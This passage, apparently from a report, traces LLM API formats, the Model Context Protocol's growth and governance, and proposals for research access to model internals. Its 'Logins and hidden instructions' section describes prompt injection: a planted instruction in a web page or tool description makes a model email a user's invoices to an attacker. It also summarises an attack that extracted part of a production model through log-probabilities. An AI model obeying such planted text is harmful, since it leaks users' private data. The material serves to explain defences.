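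OpenAI also changes the format without consulting the companies that copy it. It replaced `functions` with `tools` and `max_tokens` with `max_completion_tokens`, and for its newer models it renamed the `system` role `developer`. Some fields don't work with all of OpenAI's own models. Google Cloud handles the changes by accepting both old and new names. Other companies add their own fields. For example, Poolside's *Create chat completion* includes `top_k` and `min_p`, two controls on randomness that OpenAI's version lacks. A server's developers can add a field without asking anyone, which later let users of open-weight models get activations from the same kind of request.

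Larger differences separate chat completions from the formats that the leading companies designed for themselves. Ding compares four of them.

| | OpenAI Chat Completions | Anthropic Messages | Google GenAI | OpenAI Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | `messages` | `messages` | `contents` | `input`, a list of items |
| Content | Plain text or a list of parts | List of blocks | List of parts | Items, each with a type |
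| Tool call | Entry in `tool_calls` | Block within the content | `functionCall` | Separate item |
| Streaming | Pieces of the message | Events of several types | Pieces of a candidate answer | Events about the response |
| Reasoning | No place for it | `thinking` | `thought` | Separate item |

The last row matters most for recent models, which often write out their reasoning before the answer. Chat completions dates from before such models were common and has no standard place for the reasoning. Google's compatible endpoint can include it in the ordinary answer, marked with tags, and a program that doesn't handle the tags would show it to the user.

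Translation software can hide many of these differences. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool, converts chat completions requests for more than 100 providers. Ding objects that this makes one company's format the common one, so anything that chat completions doesn't support gets lost. Ding's own tool, LLM-Rosetta, translates each format into a neutral one that combines the features of all four, then into the format the recipient needs. As with ONNX, using a shared intermediate format reduces the number of converters needed.

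Ding concludes that the formats differ mostly in arrangement and very little in meaning. Messages, images and tool calls survived translation between every pair of formats. The evidence is fairly weak, because only ten of the 1,364 tests covered translation between providers, and Ding wrote the tests alongside the software. Better evidence comes from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, where LLM-Rosetta replaced about 2,000 lines of hand-written conversion code in the gateway to several providers' models. But it took 13 trial versions to find problems such as streaming events that arrive in an inconsistent order.

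LLM-Rosetta drops features that have no equivalent in the receiving format, and records a warning. Examples are Anthropic's option to mark part of a prompt for reuse, which makes repeated requests cheaper, and the data Google can return to link an answer to its sources. A developer who depends on a feature that only one company offers can't switch providers without losing it, however good the translation is.

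### Two more formats divide the convention

OpenAI introduced its Responses API on 11 March 2025. It returns a list of items, such as a message, a tool call or a piece of reasoning, whereas chat completions puts everything inside one message. OpenAI can also store the conversation, so the user's program sends only the new message and the identifier of the previous response. In the ten-turn example above, the program would send about 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000, though the model still needs the earlier text as input.

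Responses also came with tools that OpenAI runs on its own servers, including web search and a search of the customer's files. This makes it harder to copy in full than chat completions, because a company needs storage and a search engine as well as a model. OpenAI said its aim was to make agents easier to build. Any intent to make customers less likely to leave is an inference, but the design would have that effect on those who use the stored conversations and built-in tools.

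OpenAI said it would support chat completions "indefinitely" and called it "an industry standard" in a guide that *OpenAI API* (Willison, 2025) quotes. It would also keep adding new models there, except those whose abilities depended on built-in tools or on several calls to the model. But OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects, so developers who stay with chat completions may wait longer for some features or never get them. Simon Willison, a programmer who maintains an open-source tool for using language models, had been worrying about an industry "building clones of one proprietary API that might change in the future". His own tool was affected because several of its plugins relied on code he had written for chat completions.

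Anthropic kept its own format, Messages, which puts the developer's instructions in a separate field instead of a message and divides all content into typed blocks. Other companies had little reason to copy it until the arrival of Claude Code, Anthropic's popular programming agent, which sends its requests in that format. By January 2026 Ollama had announced support for Messages. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* quotes the AI educator Sam Witteveen, who expected that people would soon use Claude Code with good models on their own computers. As with LangChain in 2023, servers had a reason to adopt a format because people already wanted to use software that relied on it.

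By spring 2026 llama.cpp's server accepted chat completions, Responses and Messages. Because a server can support several formats at once, the split does less harm than the incompatibility in Farrell and Saloner's model, where firms commit irrevocably to different designs. Translation also adds almost no delay. Ding measured less than a ten-thousandth of a second for a typical conversion, while a model takes at least a tenth of a second to answer. The lasting burden is maintenance, since developers have to update every server and translator as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make separate changes.

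### Open Responses

In January 2026 a group of companies and open-source projects published Open Responses, a public specification based on OpenAI's Responses API. InfoQ credits OpenAI with the release, while Ding's references credit OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one API. The launch partners also included Hugging Face, Vercel, LM Studio, Ollama and vLLM. They mattered because they made much of the software that serves open-weight models. In *Open Responses*, Willison expected OpenRouter alone to make almost every existing model available through the new format.

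The specification defines the items in a response, the events a server sends while streaming, and how tools are handled. Internal tools run on the provider's servers, so a model can search documents several times and return a finished summary in response to a single request. The developer's program runs external tools, and the model pauses until they finish. Providers may also define their own item types for features that others don't have.

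Open Responses specifies where a model's reasoning goes in a reply, but each provider decides how much of it to disclose. A reasoning item may contain the full text, a summary or protected content that the developer can't read, so a provider can follow the specification and reveal almost nothing. The same could happen with an interface to model internals if providers agreed on a format for activations without agreeing to provide any.

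A provider can check its server with a public set of six tests, which cover plain text, streaming, tool use, multi-turn conversations, images and structured output. LLM-Rosetta passes all six, which is useful outside evidence because Ding otherwise tested the software alone. Willison welcomed the tests but pointed out that they check only servers. Developers of programs that send requests have no comparable way to check whether those programs handle every kind of reply correctly.

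By July 2026 the supporters listed on the Open Responses website also included OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon's cloud division, Databricks, Red Hat and Llama Stack. The list doesn't show how fully each supporter has implemented the specification. Anthropic and Google, which have competing formats, were not on it.

Their absence gives some weight to the main objection, that an "open" standard built on OpenAI's design isn't neutral. InfoQ quotes a developer, Rituraj Pramanik, who called this "slightly ironic, but practical", because developers waste so much time connecting different formats. Willison would have preferred a standard based on chat completions, which more products had already copied, but accepted that Responses was better suited to models that reason. The project has a charter and takes outside contributions, so OpenAI doesn't formally control the text, but it keeps a practical advantage.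 When OpenAI adds a feature to its own API, the project must either add it to the standard or let the standard differ from the API. A feature from Anthropic or Google starts as an extension that other providers can ignore. Ding's neutral format avoids that bias, but it is one researcher's project and lacks the backing of the companies that serve most models.

### A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force

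These formats have come closest to a recognised standards body through a proposal by two engineers at Red Hat and one at the telephone company Verizon. *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2026) describes the Responses API as a de facto standard and suggests additions for services that pass requests on to several providers. A program could set the model to "auto" and state a maximum cost or delay, and the service would choose a provider and report which one it used. If that provider failed, the service could switch to another.

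The proposal leaves OpenAI to define the underlying API. OpenAI's formats are also easy to mix up. The proposal's own examples send requests to the Responses address but put the conversation in `messages` and the answer in `choices`, which are the field names from chat completions.

The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Chen and colleagues submitted it as individuals in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026, and the revision expired on 15 September 2026. The IETF's records listed no group that had adopted the draft and no plan to publish it. The draft names the Network Management Research Group as its venue, but that group belongs to the Internet Research Task Force, a sister organisation that studies long-term questions and does not set standards.

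## 2024 to 2026: the Model Context Protocol passes from one company to a foundation

A chat completions request can list the tools available to a model, but developers still have to write the code that connects each tool to their application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises that connection. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it within six months. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

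### Fifty connectors or fifteen

MCP saves work in the same way as ONNX. If *M* applications each need to use *N* tools, developers must write up to *M* × *N* connectors without a shared protocol, but only *M* + *N* with one. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives the example of five AI applications and ten internal systems, which need 50 separate connectors. With MCP, they need 15. An eleventh system would add five connectors without MCP and one with it.

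Several companies had already tried to solve this problem, each for its own products. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT plugins and function calling, the earlier name for tool calls. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer who later joined MCP's steering committee, told GitHub that such attempts "just didn't get much traction".

Engineers at Anthropic kept writing similar connection code for different prototypes. In the summer of 2024 one of them, David Soria Parra, proposed an open protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and they built it over the next few months. It caught on inside the company first. GitHub quotes another Anthropic employee recalling an internal hackathon where every entry used MCP.

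### One exchange, step by step

MCP defines three roles. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude's desktop app or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of a company's documents. The client is the part of the host that communicates with a server, and a host runs one client for each server.

Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format in which a request contains a method's name and its parameters. A server may run on the user's computer or on a remote machine that the client reaches over the web. The table traces a document search based on the sample requests in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. It uses the version of the protocol that was current until July 2026.

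| Sender | Message | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Client | `initialize` | Protocol version, the application's name and the optional features it supports |
| Server | Reply | The server's own features and, on some remote servers, a session ID |
| Client | `initialized` | Confirmation that work can begin |
| Client | `tools/list` | A request for the list of tools |
| Server | Reply | A tool called `search_docs`, with a description and the arguments it takes |
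| Client | `tools/call` | `search_docs`, with the query "MCP spec" |
| Server | Reply | The search results |

After the server returns the list of tools, the host passes their descriptions to the model, which outputs an ordinary tool call for `search_docs`. The host may prompt the user for approval before the client sends the request to the server.

Servers can also offer resources, such as documents and images, and prompts, which are templates for common tasks. In each case the server receives very little information about the model. A tool call, for example, contains the tool's name and arguments but no activations or log-probabilities. An AI company can therefore adopt MCP without revealing how its models work.

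### From release to adoption by rivals

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 with working software. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* lists the specification, software development kits (SDKs, libraries that handle the protocol's messages) and support in Claude's desktop app. Anthropic also supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and other systems. A developer could connect Claude to a database that day without waiting for any other company to adopt the protocol.

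The first outside adopters included Block and several makers of programming tools. Willison (2024) noted on the day of the release that the code editor Zed and Sourcegraph's coding assistant Cody had already announced their own implementations. Programming tools were a natural place to start because their users need models to read files, documentation and bug reports, and can install a server themselves. The ability to install a server mattered because Claude could at first use only servers on the user's computer.

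On 26 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people love MCP" and announced support in the Agents SDK, with support in ChatGPT's desktop app and the Responses API to follow. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the move notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. In April, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, promised support in the Gemini models and SDK, according to Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*.

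On 19 May Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub joined the protocol's steering committee (Xinhua, *GitHub, Microsoft join Anthropic's MCP steering committee*, 2025). Microsoft also announced a private preview of MCP in Windows 11 to let AI agents work with Windows applications (SiliconANGLE, *AI agents unleashed in Windows with Model Context Protocol*, 2025). Its product teams were also building MCP servers because, according to Microsoft (2025), a team could build a server once and use it with any MCP client.

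Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, and ChatGPT had far more users than Claude. OpenAI adopted MCP anyway because the network that mattered here was the collection of available tools, and its plugins had not built one worth protecting. Writing a client gave OpenAI access to every existing MCP server, and it gave up nothing, since its models could still request tools through function calling and its developers could still write their own connectors. Altman cited only MCP's popularity, so this explanation is an inference.

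Anthropic lost any chance of keeping MCP servers exclusive to Claude. In return, developers had more reason to write new servers that Claude could use, because they could now reach ChatGPT's users too.

### What the adoption figures measure

Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported in December 2025 that MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers and that its Python and TypeScript SDKs were downloaded over 97 million times a month. Claude's directory listed more than 75 connectors that used MCP.

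The download figure is a poor guide to the number of users. Software teams often run automated tests that install every library afresh, and a team that does so 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month without adding a user. Other programs also include the SDKs, so people may download them without knowing it. The server count is a poor guide to use because publishing a server is easy and nobody has to use it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Research Report*, based on the experience of working developers, found more people building MCP servers than using them, and called use in production "largely an unsolved problem". *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025), an article from the same research, drew on more than 40 developers and still described adoption as widespread.

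Counts of MCP contributors differ. The Agentic AI Foundation's dashboard shows 17,327 contributors and a first contribution in July 2019, five years before the protocol existed. The project's own count is about 2,500, from a post that Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026) reproduces.

The growth is still too large to dismiss. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that by July 2026 downloads exceeded 400 million a month and Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers. By November the SDKs had been downloaded more than 5 billion times, including more than 4.5 billion in the previous year.

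Reports from individual companies are more informative than download counts. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, said in July 2026 that agents were making nearly 20 percent of its monthly interactive queries, and attributed this to the adoption of MCP. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Uber engineers reported 1,500 active agents a month and more than 60,000 agent runs a week. Uber's figures are for agents rather than MCP calls, but the company was using MCP in its daily work.

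### The gift to the Agentic AI Foundation

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund with its own governing board inside the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Block contributed goose, a program for building AI agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for giving coding agents instructions about a project. The transfer came just over a year after MCP's release, compared with about two years for a similar move by ONNX.

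The Linux Foundation told The Stack that Block had approached it first, looking for a neutral home for goose, a program Block had released in January 2025. Anthropic wanted the same thing for MCP, the two companies decided that one foundation would be stronger than two, and OpenAI soon joined them.

The eight founding platinum members each paid $350,000, for a total of $2.8 million. Platinum membership gives a company a seat on the governing board, a say in the budget and in which new projects the foundation accepts, and full votes on policy. Gold membership costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for a shared seat. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed 18 gold members at the start, including IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP.

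Each project's maintainers and steering committees make its technical decisions, and the fee does not buy a vote on the protocol's text. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks. Anthropic said MCP's governance would not change. Under rules the project adopted in July 2025, anyone may propose a change, and a small group called the Core Maintainers decides which proposals go into each release.

Anthropic therefore gave up legal control while keeping much of its practical influence. It can no longer take back the name or set terms for using it, which is what a rival building products on MCP would worry about most. But Soria Parra, who still works at Anthropic, remains a lead maintainer. The other lead maintainer, Den Delimarsky, was a Microsoft engineer when Anthropic gave MCP away. Engineers from competing companies seem to work together fairly easily. Cooper told GitHub that he thought of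 himself as meeting with particular people he knew at Anthropic or Google, rather than with the companies.

By 22 October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, though some may have joined for projects other than MCP. The newest included the Gates Foundation, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Chinese technology company Ant Group (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology joined as an associate member, but MCP remains a consortium specification, not a formal standard.

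### A2A, from rival to companion

Google introduced one of those projects, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, the same month it announced support for MCP. While MCP connects an agent to tools and data, A2A lets one agent give work to another. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to contact it. Other agents read the card, agree on a format such as text or audio, and hand over a task.

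A travel assistant could use MCP to query a database of flights, then use A2A to ask a hotel company's agent to arrange a room. The hotel company could also offer its agent through an MCP server as a tool called `book_hotel`. This overlap made the two protocols possible rivals, although Google presented A2A as a complement to MCP from the start.

A software company can support both MCP and A2A with modest effort, as inference servers do with the competing chat formats. Microsoft backed both protocols in May 2025, as CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025) reported, and Amazon's cloud division later did too. In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation accepted A2A as a project alongside MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations supporting A2A.

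### Why the 2026 revision dropped sessions

Anthropic designed MCP for an application and a server on the same computer. The two opened a connection, exchanged information about themselves, and stored it until the connection closed. Companies then began to run servers for thousands of remote users, which requires many copies of the same server and a load balancer to spread requests among them.

Suppose a load balancer sends each request to one of four server copies at random. The `initialize` message creates a session on one copy, and the other three have no record of it. The request for the list of tools and the tool call that follows each have a one in four chance of reaching the right copy, so both succeed in only one of 16 attempts on average. Companies avoided this by always sending a user to the same copy or by giving all copies a shared store of sessions, but both methods add cost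 and new ways to fail. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) adds that a broken connection could also wipe out the session, forcing the client to start again.

Developers began debating a version without sessions in June 2025, and the maintainers released it on 28 July 2026 as specification 2026-07-28. It removes the introductory exchange and the session ID. Each request now carries the protocol version, the application's name and the features it supports, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client that already has the details of `search_docs` can call it in its first message. A client can also send an optional `server/discover` request beforehand to find out what a server supports.

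MCP's maintainers accepted some repetition in every request to make servers easier to run. OpenAI had taken the opposite approach with its Responses API, which stores conversations.

Applications may still need to keep information between calls. A shopping server can return an ID such as `bkt_123` for a new basket, and the model includes that ID when it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the model can see the ID and pass it from one tool to another.

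Servers also need a new way to ask the user something during a call. Previously they sent the question over a connection that both sides had to keep open. Now the server replies with its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. Supabase, a database company whose server already ran without sessions, plans to use this to ask users to confirm the price of a new project or approve a command that would delete data.

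The break made extra work for people who had already built servers. Real Python (2026) called the month the most disruptive for MCP since its launch, partly because the new Python SDK renamed the class that most Python servers rely on. PPC Land (2026) described advertising technology companies having to rebuild servers they had only recently finished. Some SDKs soften the change. The Ruby SDK, for instance, can serve old and new clients side by side.

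### Extensions and a policy for removing features

The July revision also gives optional features, called extensions, a formal place outside the core protocol. Each extension has its own name, maintainers and version number. The client and server list the extensions they support, and the basic connection still works if they share none.

The first official extension, MCP Apps, lets a server show an interactive page, such as a map, inside a conversation. It grew out of OpenAI's toolkit for ChatGPT apps and a project by two outside developers, Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef. Amazon's cloud division contributed another extension, Tasks, which handles work that takes minutes or hours. The server returns a task ID, and the client checks back later for the result. Rivals of Anthropic have supplied important parts of the design, which is stronger evidence of shared control than the foundation's membership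 list.

Until 2026 the project had no formal rules for removing features, and Jaiswal notes that breaking changes could arrive without warning. Maintainers must now mark a feature as deprecated at least 12 months before they remove it. They applied the rule first to three original features:

- Roots told a server which folders it should work in. Developers can pass the folder as an argument to a tool instead.
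- Logging sent a server's log messages to the client. Developers can use ordinary monitoring software for this.
- Sampling let a server ask the host's model to write something. Servers should now call a model company's API directly.

A server that used sampling worked with whatever model the user had and needed no account with a model company. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) acknowledges that removing sampling may make servers less portable between models, but supports the change because it keeps the protocol smaller.

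In November 2026 the maintainers moved to two releases a year, with the next on 30 March 2027. The three features must stay in that release, so September 2027 is the earliest they could be removed. A proposal that isn't ready will wait for a later release, according to the Model Context Protocol project. This limits the main weakness of committees in Farrell and Saloner's model, because disagreement over one feature no longer delays the others.

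The maintainers also can't approve a major proposal until it has matching tests, which chat completions never had. *MCP Is Growing Up* argues that without tests, a standard can drift towards whatever the largest implementation does.

### Logins and hidden instructions

The first version of MCP had no standard way for a remote server to check who was calling. Most servers ran on users' own computers, with whatever access the user gave them. During 2025 contributors, led by Delimarsky, added OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user approves access on a service's own login page, and the application receives a token that grants limited access instead of a password. GitHub credits this work with making remote servers practical for large companies.

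OAuth fits MCP awkwardly because one client may deal with dozens of servers, each with its own login system. An attacker running a malicious login system could trick a client into handing over a code issued by a legitimate one, then exchange the code for access to the user's data. Under the July revision, login systems should include their identifier in their replies, and a client must check it before using the code. A client must also keep the credentials from each login system separate. A new extension lets a company's administrator approve a server once for all employees.

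These changes fix specific weaknesses, but they depend on a person being present to approve access in a browser. The Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap says that more and more callers are agents running in data centres while the user is away. Some rely on copied API keys or long-lived tokens. The maintainers are working on standard ways for servers to recognise such agents and for an agent to pass on only part of its authority.

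Better logins do not prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Tool descriptions and results reach the model as text, and models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those planted by someone else. Suppose a user connects one server that reads email and another that reads web pages, and a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's latest invoices to a certain address. If the model obeys, every MCP message is valid and every login is genuine, because the user did grant access to the email account. The operator of a malicious server can also put the instruction in a tool description, which the model reads before anyone calls the tool.

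MCP makes dangerous combinations of servers easy to assemble, though it did not create this problem. Users mix servers from different suppliers, and no supplier knows what else is connected. James Hood, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, described the most dangerous mix as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Amazon labels each of its servers with whichever of these three properties it has, and scans the combinations its teams set up.

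The protocol offers only partial protection. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive so that the host knows when to ask for approval, but a dishonest server author can label a destructive tool as harmless. The new way of asking for confirmation has the same limit because the server chooses whether to ask. Protection still depends mostly on the host and on users reading approval requests carefully, which people tend to stop doing when there are many.

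The revision also moves some risk onto tool developers. In the shopping example, if a server accepted any basket ID without checking who owned the basket, someone who learned another customer's basket ID could change that basket. *MCP Is Growing Up* warns developers to limit what each ID can do, check it on every call and make it expire.

Long lists of tools are another common complaint. If each description takes 200 tokens, a server with 100 tools adds 20,000 tokens to the model's input before the user has asked anything, and models choose tools less accurately from long lists. The July revision lets clients store a server's list and keeps the tools in the same order. The fixed order lowers the cost, because many model companies charge less for input that begins with the same text as an earlier request, but the model still has to process the whole list. The maintainers plan to let servers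 show a few tools first and reveal others as the conversation becomes more specific.

The protocol's handling of tool results also needs work. A server may return the same result in more than one form, such as plain text and structured data, and its developer cannot know which form a given application will show to the model. The August roadmap lists a single clear rule for this among its priorities.

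## 2021 to 2024: the first proposals for a research interface to model internals

Researchers who wanted to study a model's activations had to use an open-weight model or work for a developer, because neither chat completions nor MCP gives outsiders access to them. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups proposed a research API, a controlled service that would let approved outsiders study a closed model in more depth than ordinary customers can.

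### What commercial APIs let outsiders see

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) listed what three companies' APIs offered on 10 August 2023. Fine-tuning, in the third row, means training a finished model further on new examples.

| Form of access | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | For up to five likely tokens | No | No |
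| Fine-tuning | Base GPT-3 models only | Not as standard | No |
| Reading weights, activations or gradients | No | No | No |
| Changing weights or activations | No | No | No |
| Related models of different sizes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Details of architecture and training | No | No | No |

Log-probabilities were the closest customers could get to the model's internals, and researchers used them to measure how strongly a model favoured one answer over another. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) compared the log-probabilities of candidate answers to test whether models could follow beliefs about other people's beliefs. Some of Google's models had a scoring API that returned log-probabilities for up to four candidates. OpenAI's API had no such function, so the researchers set `logit_bias` to 100 for each candidate to push it into the reply. They blamed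 the difference on the lack of "standardised formats or conventions" among APIs.

### How providers restricted log-probabilities

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that log-probabilities could also reveal part of a commercial model that its developer had kept secret. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs.

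In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from using `logprobs` together with `echo`, which repeats the prompt in the reply. Together, the settings had let researchers measure the probability the model assigned to text they chose. After the change, they could get log-probabilities only for text the model generated.

After another change in early March 2024, `logit_bias` still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer affected the log-probabilities it reported, according to *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March and adds that customers could now see the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. Customers could no longer use `logit_bias` to choose which tokens' log-probabilities they saw, so the method in the theory-of-mind study would now fail for any candidate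 outside the top 20.

Later models are even more restrictive. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, lists `logprobs`, `top_logprobs` and `logit_bias` as unsupported on OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. Microsoft gives no reason, but secrecy may not be the cause, because the list also includes the settings that discourage repetition. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested newer models got log-probabilities from some of them, but only with certain combinations of settings.

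Companies that copied OpenAI's format did not always include `logprobs`. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a post on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible endpoint had rejected a request because it contained the field. The reply was that Google did not support it yet.

A shared interface can therefore provide less information when one of its fields exposes a secret. The field stays in the format, but providers can leave it empty, much as they can withhold a model's reasoning under Open Responses. They would have more reason to do so with an interface to internals, because activations reveal far more about a model than the log-probabilities of a few tokens. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the weights "without significant difficulty". The weights of open-weight models are already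 public, so their developers could keep filling in fields that developers of closed models leave empty.

### Structured access

A remote interface to model internals existed before anyone proposed one for outsiders. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers described Garçon, an in-house system for inspecting and altering large models that ran on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain that Garçon let researchers attach any code to a model. This made it unsafe for researchers to share a running copy of the model, so each needed their own. That was acceptable inside one company but would be a serious obstacle for a public service.

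*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the argument for giving outsiders controlled access. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model but controls what they do with it and whether they can modify or copy it. OpenAI's GPT-3 API was an early example.

Shevlane starts from the fact that a model file is both information and a tool. Publishing only part of the information rarely prevents bad uses while allowing good ones. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the code needed to generate text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use all of it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can set rules, watch for violations and withdraw access later.

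The drawback is that outsiders can no longer inspect the model, and Shevlane suggested two ways to restore some of that access. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. Shevlane left open how deep the analysis could go, for example whether researchers could study single neurons or only the activations of whole layers.

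Smaller developers might not be able to afford such a service. For them, Shevlane proposed a "GitHub for structured access", a central organisation that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could do what with each. One objection to structured access is that it lets developers decide who may examine their products. The central organisation would partly address this, and governments could address the rest by requiring developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests, which examine how a model works internally.

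### A research API without the internals

Shevlane's chapter did not specify which functions researchers needed. Bucknall and Trager, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to find out. They sorted access into five categories:

- sampling, which covers answers, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens
- fine-tuning
- inspecting internals, such as weights, activations and gradients
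- modifying internals while the model runs
- "meta" access to training data, earlier versions, related models and information about how the developer built the model.

They then examined 66 papers on AI safety published since 2020. Twenty-six of the 37 papers by company researchers studied only models to which the company had internal access, compared with one of the 18 by academics. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, but five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety did.

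The sample leans towards industry, because the search began with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. The counts also show what researchers did with the access they had, which may differ from what they would have chosen. Interviews with 12 researchers help with the second problem. Seven of them, all academics, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. Open-weight models were not always a substitute. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of variables such as *x* and *y*, but the large open models of the time were poor at tracking them.

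Missing information also caused errors. One author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had never been trained that way.

Interpretability researchers needed the most access. "You'd need everything," one said. They disagreed about whether a developer could provide it safely. One thought researchers could map where a computation happens without seeing the exact numbers, while another replied that such a map would still reveal much of the model's architecture. Several admitted that their methods were immature and that most work used very small models, so a lack of access to the largest ones was not yet holding them back.

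Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer a research API with five features: information about the model, log-probabilities with a choice of sampling methods, continued access to old versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. Their design did not let outsiders inspect or modify internals, including activations, because internals were too sensitive and the methods that used them too new. They expected this to change if interpretability became reliable enough for safety tests.

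Some of their advice on control would also apply to internals. Developers could reserve sensitive functions for the most trusted researchers, and a board independent of the company's research could judge each application. An outside organisation might also run the service, much like Shevlane's central host.

### The argument that audits need internals

In January 2024, Casper, Ezell and their co-authors went further in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, arguing that auditors who see only outputs can show that a failure exists but can't show that none does. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it.

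The paper gives other reasons. An auditor without internal access can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The auditor can't rely on the model's explanation of an answer either, because it often differs from the process that produced the answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

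Auditors with internal access can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or fine-tune the model to find out whether harmful abilities remain after safety training. The paper's clearest example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could train a classifier on the model's activations to detect whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of unbiased answers, but it isn't proof, since the information could be present in a form the classifier can't detect.

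*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests show how the actual system behaves, can be repeated cheaply, and work on models of any design. The two papers are compatible, because the minimum for every audit may not be enough for some. An auditor checking whether a chatbot gives men and women different salary advice can learn a lot from its answers, but needs more than its answers to rule out a rare or hidden behaviour.

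Casper and colleagues considered three ways to protect the weights: auditors could work through an API, in a secure room at the developer's offices, or under legal duties like those of financial auditors. In one version of the API, auditors would write and debug their tests on a mock model, and the developer would then run the finished tests on the real one. The secure room has a precedent in nuclear site visits, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

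The authors also pointed out that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a few weights on their own are fairly harmless, while other data could let someone reconstruct many of the weights. So they wanted a procedure in which a developer could object to a particular request and someone else would decide. They considered designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure API to be an unsolved problem.

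### NNsight and the intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University in Boston, published a working system in July 2024. Researchers write experiments in NNsight, a Python library, and a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs them on shared models. The US National Science Foundation funds the project. Their paper cites Shevlane, Bucknall and Trager, and Casper and colleagues on the need for better access, and offers "an expressive and efficient technical standard" to meet it.

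The team first wanted to help academics study large open-weight models, which few of them can afford to run. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. The team reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61 percent of those published since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent.

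The system's central idea is the intervention graph, which describes an experiment in a form that software can store and send to another machine. As in an ONNX file, the model is a graph of operations and the values that pass between them. The experiment is a second, smaller graph, and two kinds of link connect it to the first. A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a value back into the model. If *V* and *A* are the model's values and operations, and *V′* and *A′* are the experiment's, a getter is a pair in *V* × *A′* and a setter is a pair in *V′* × *A*.

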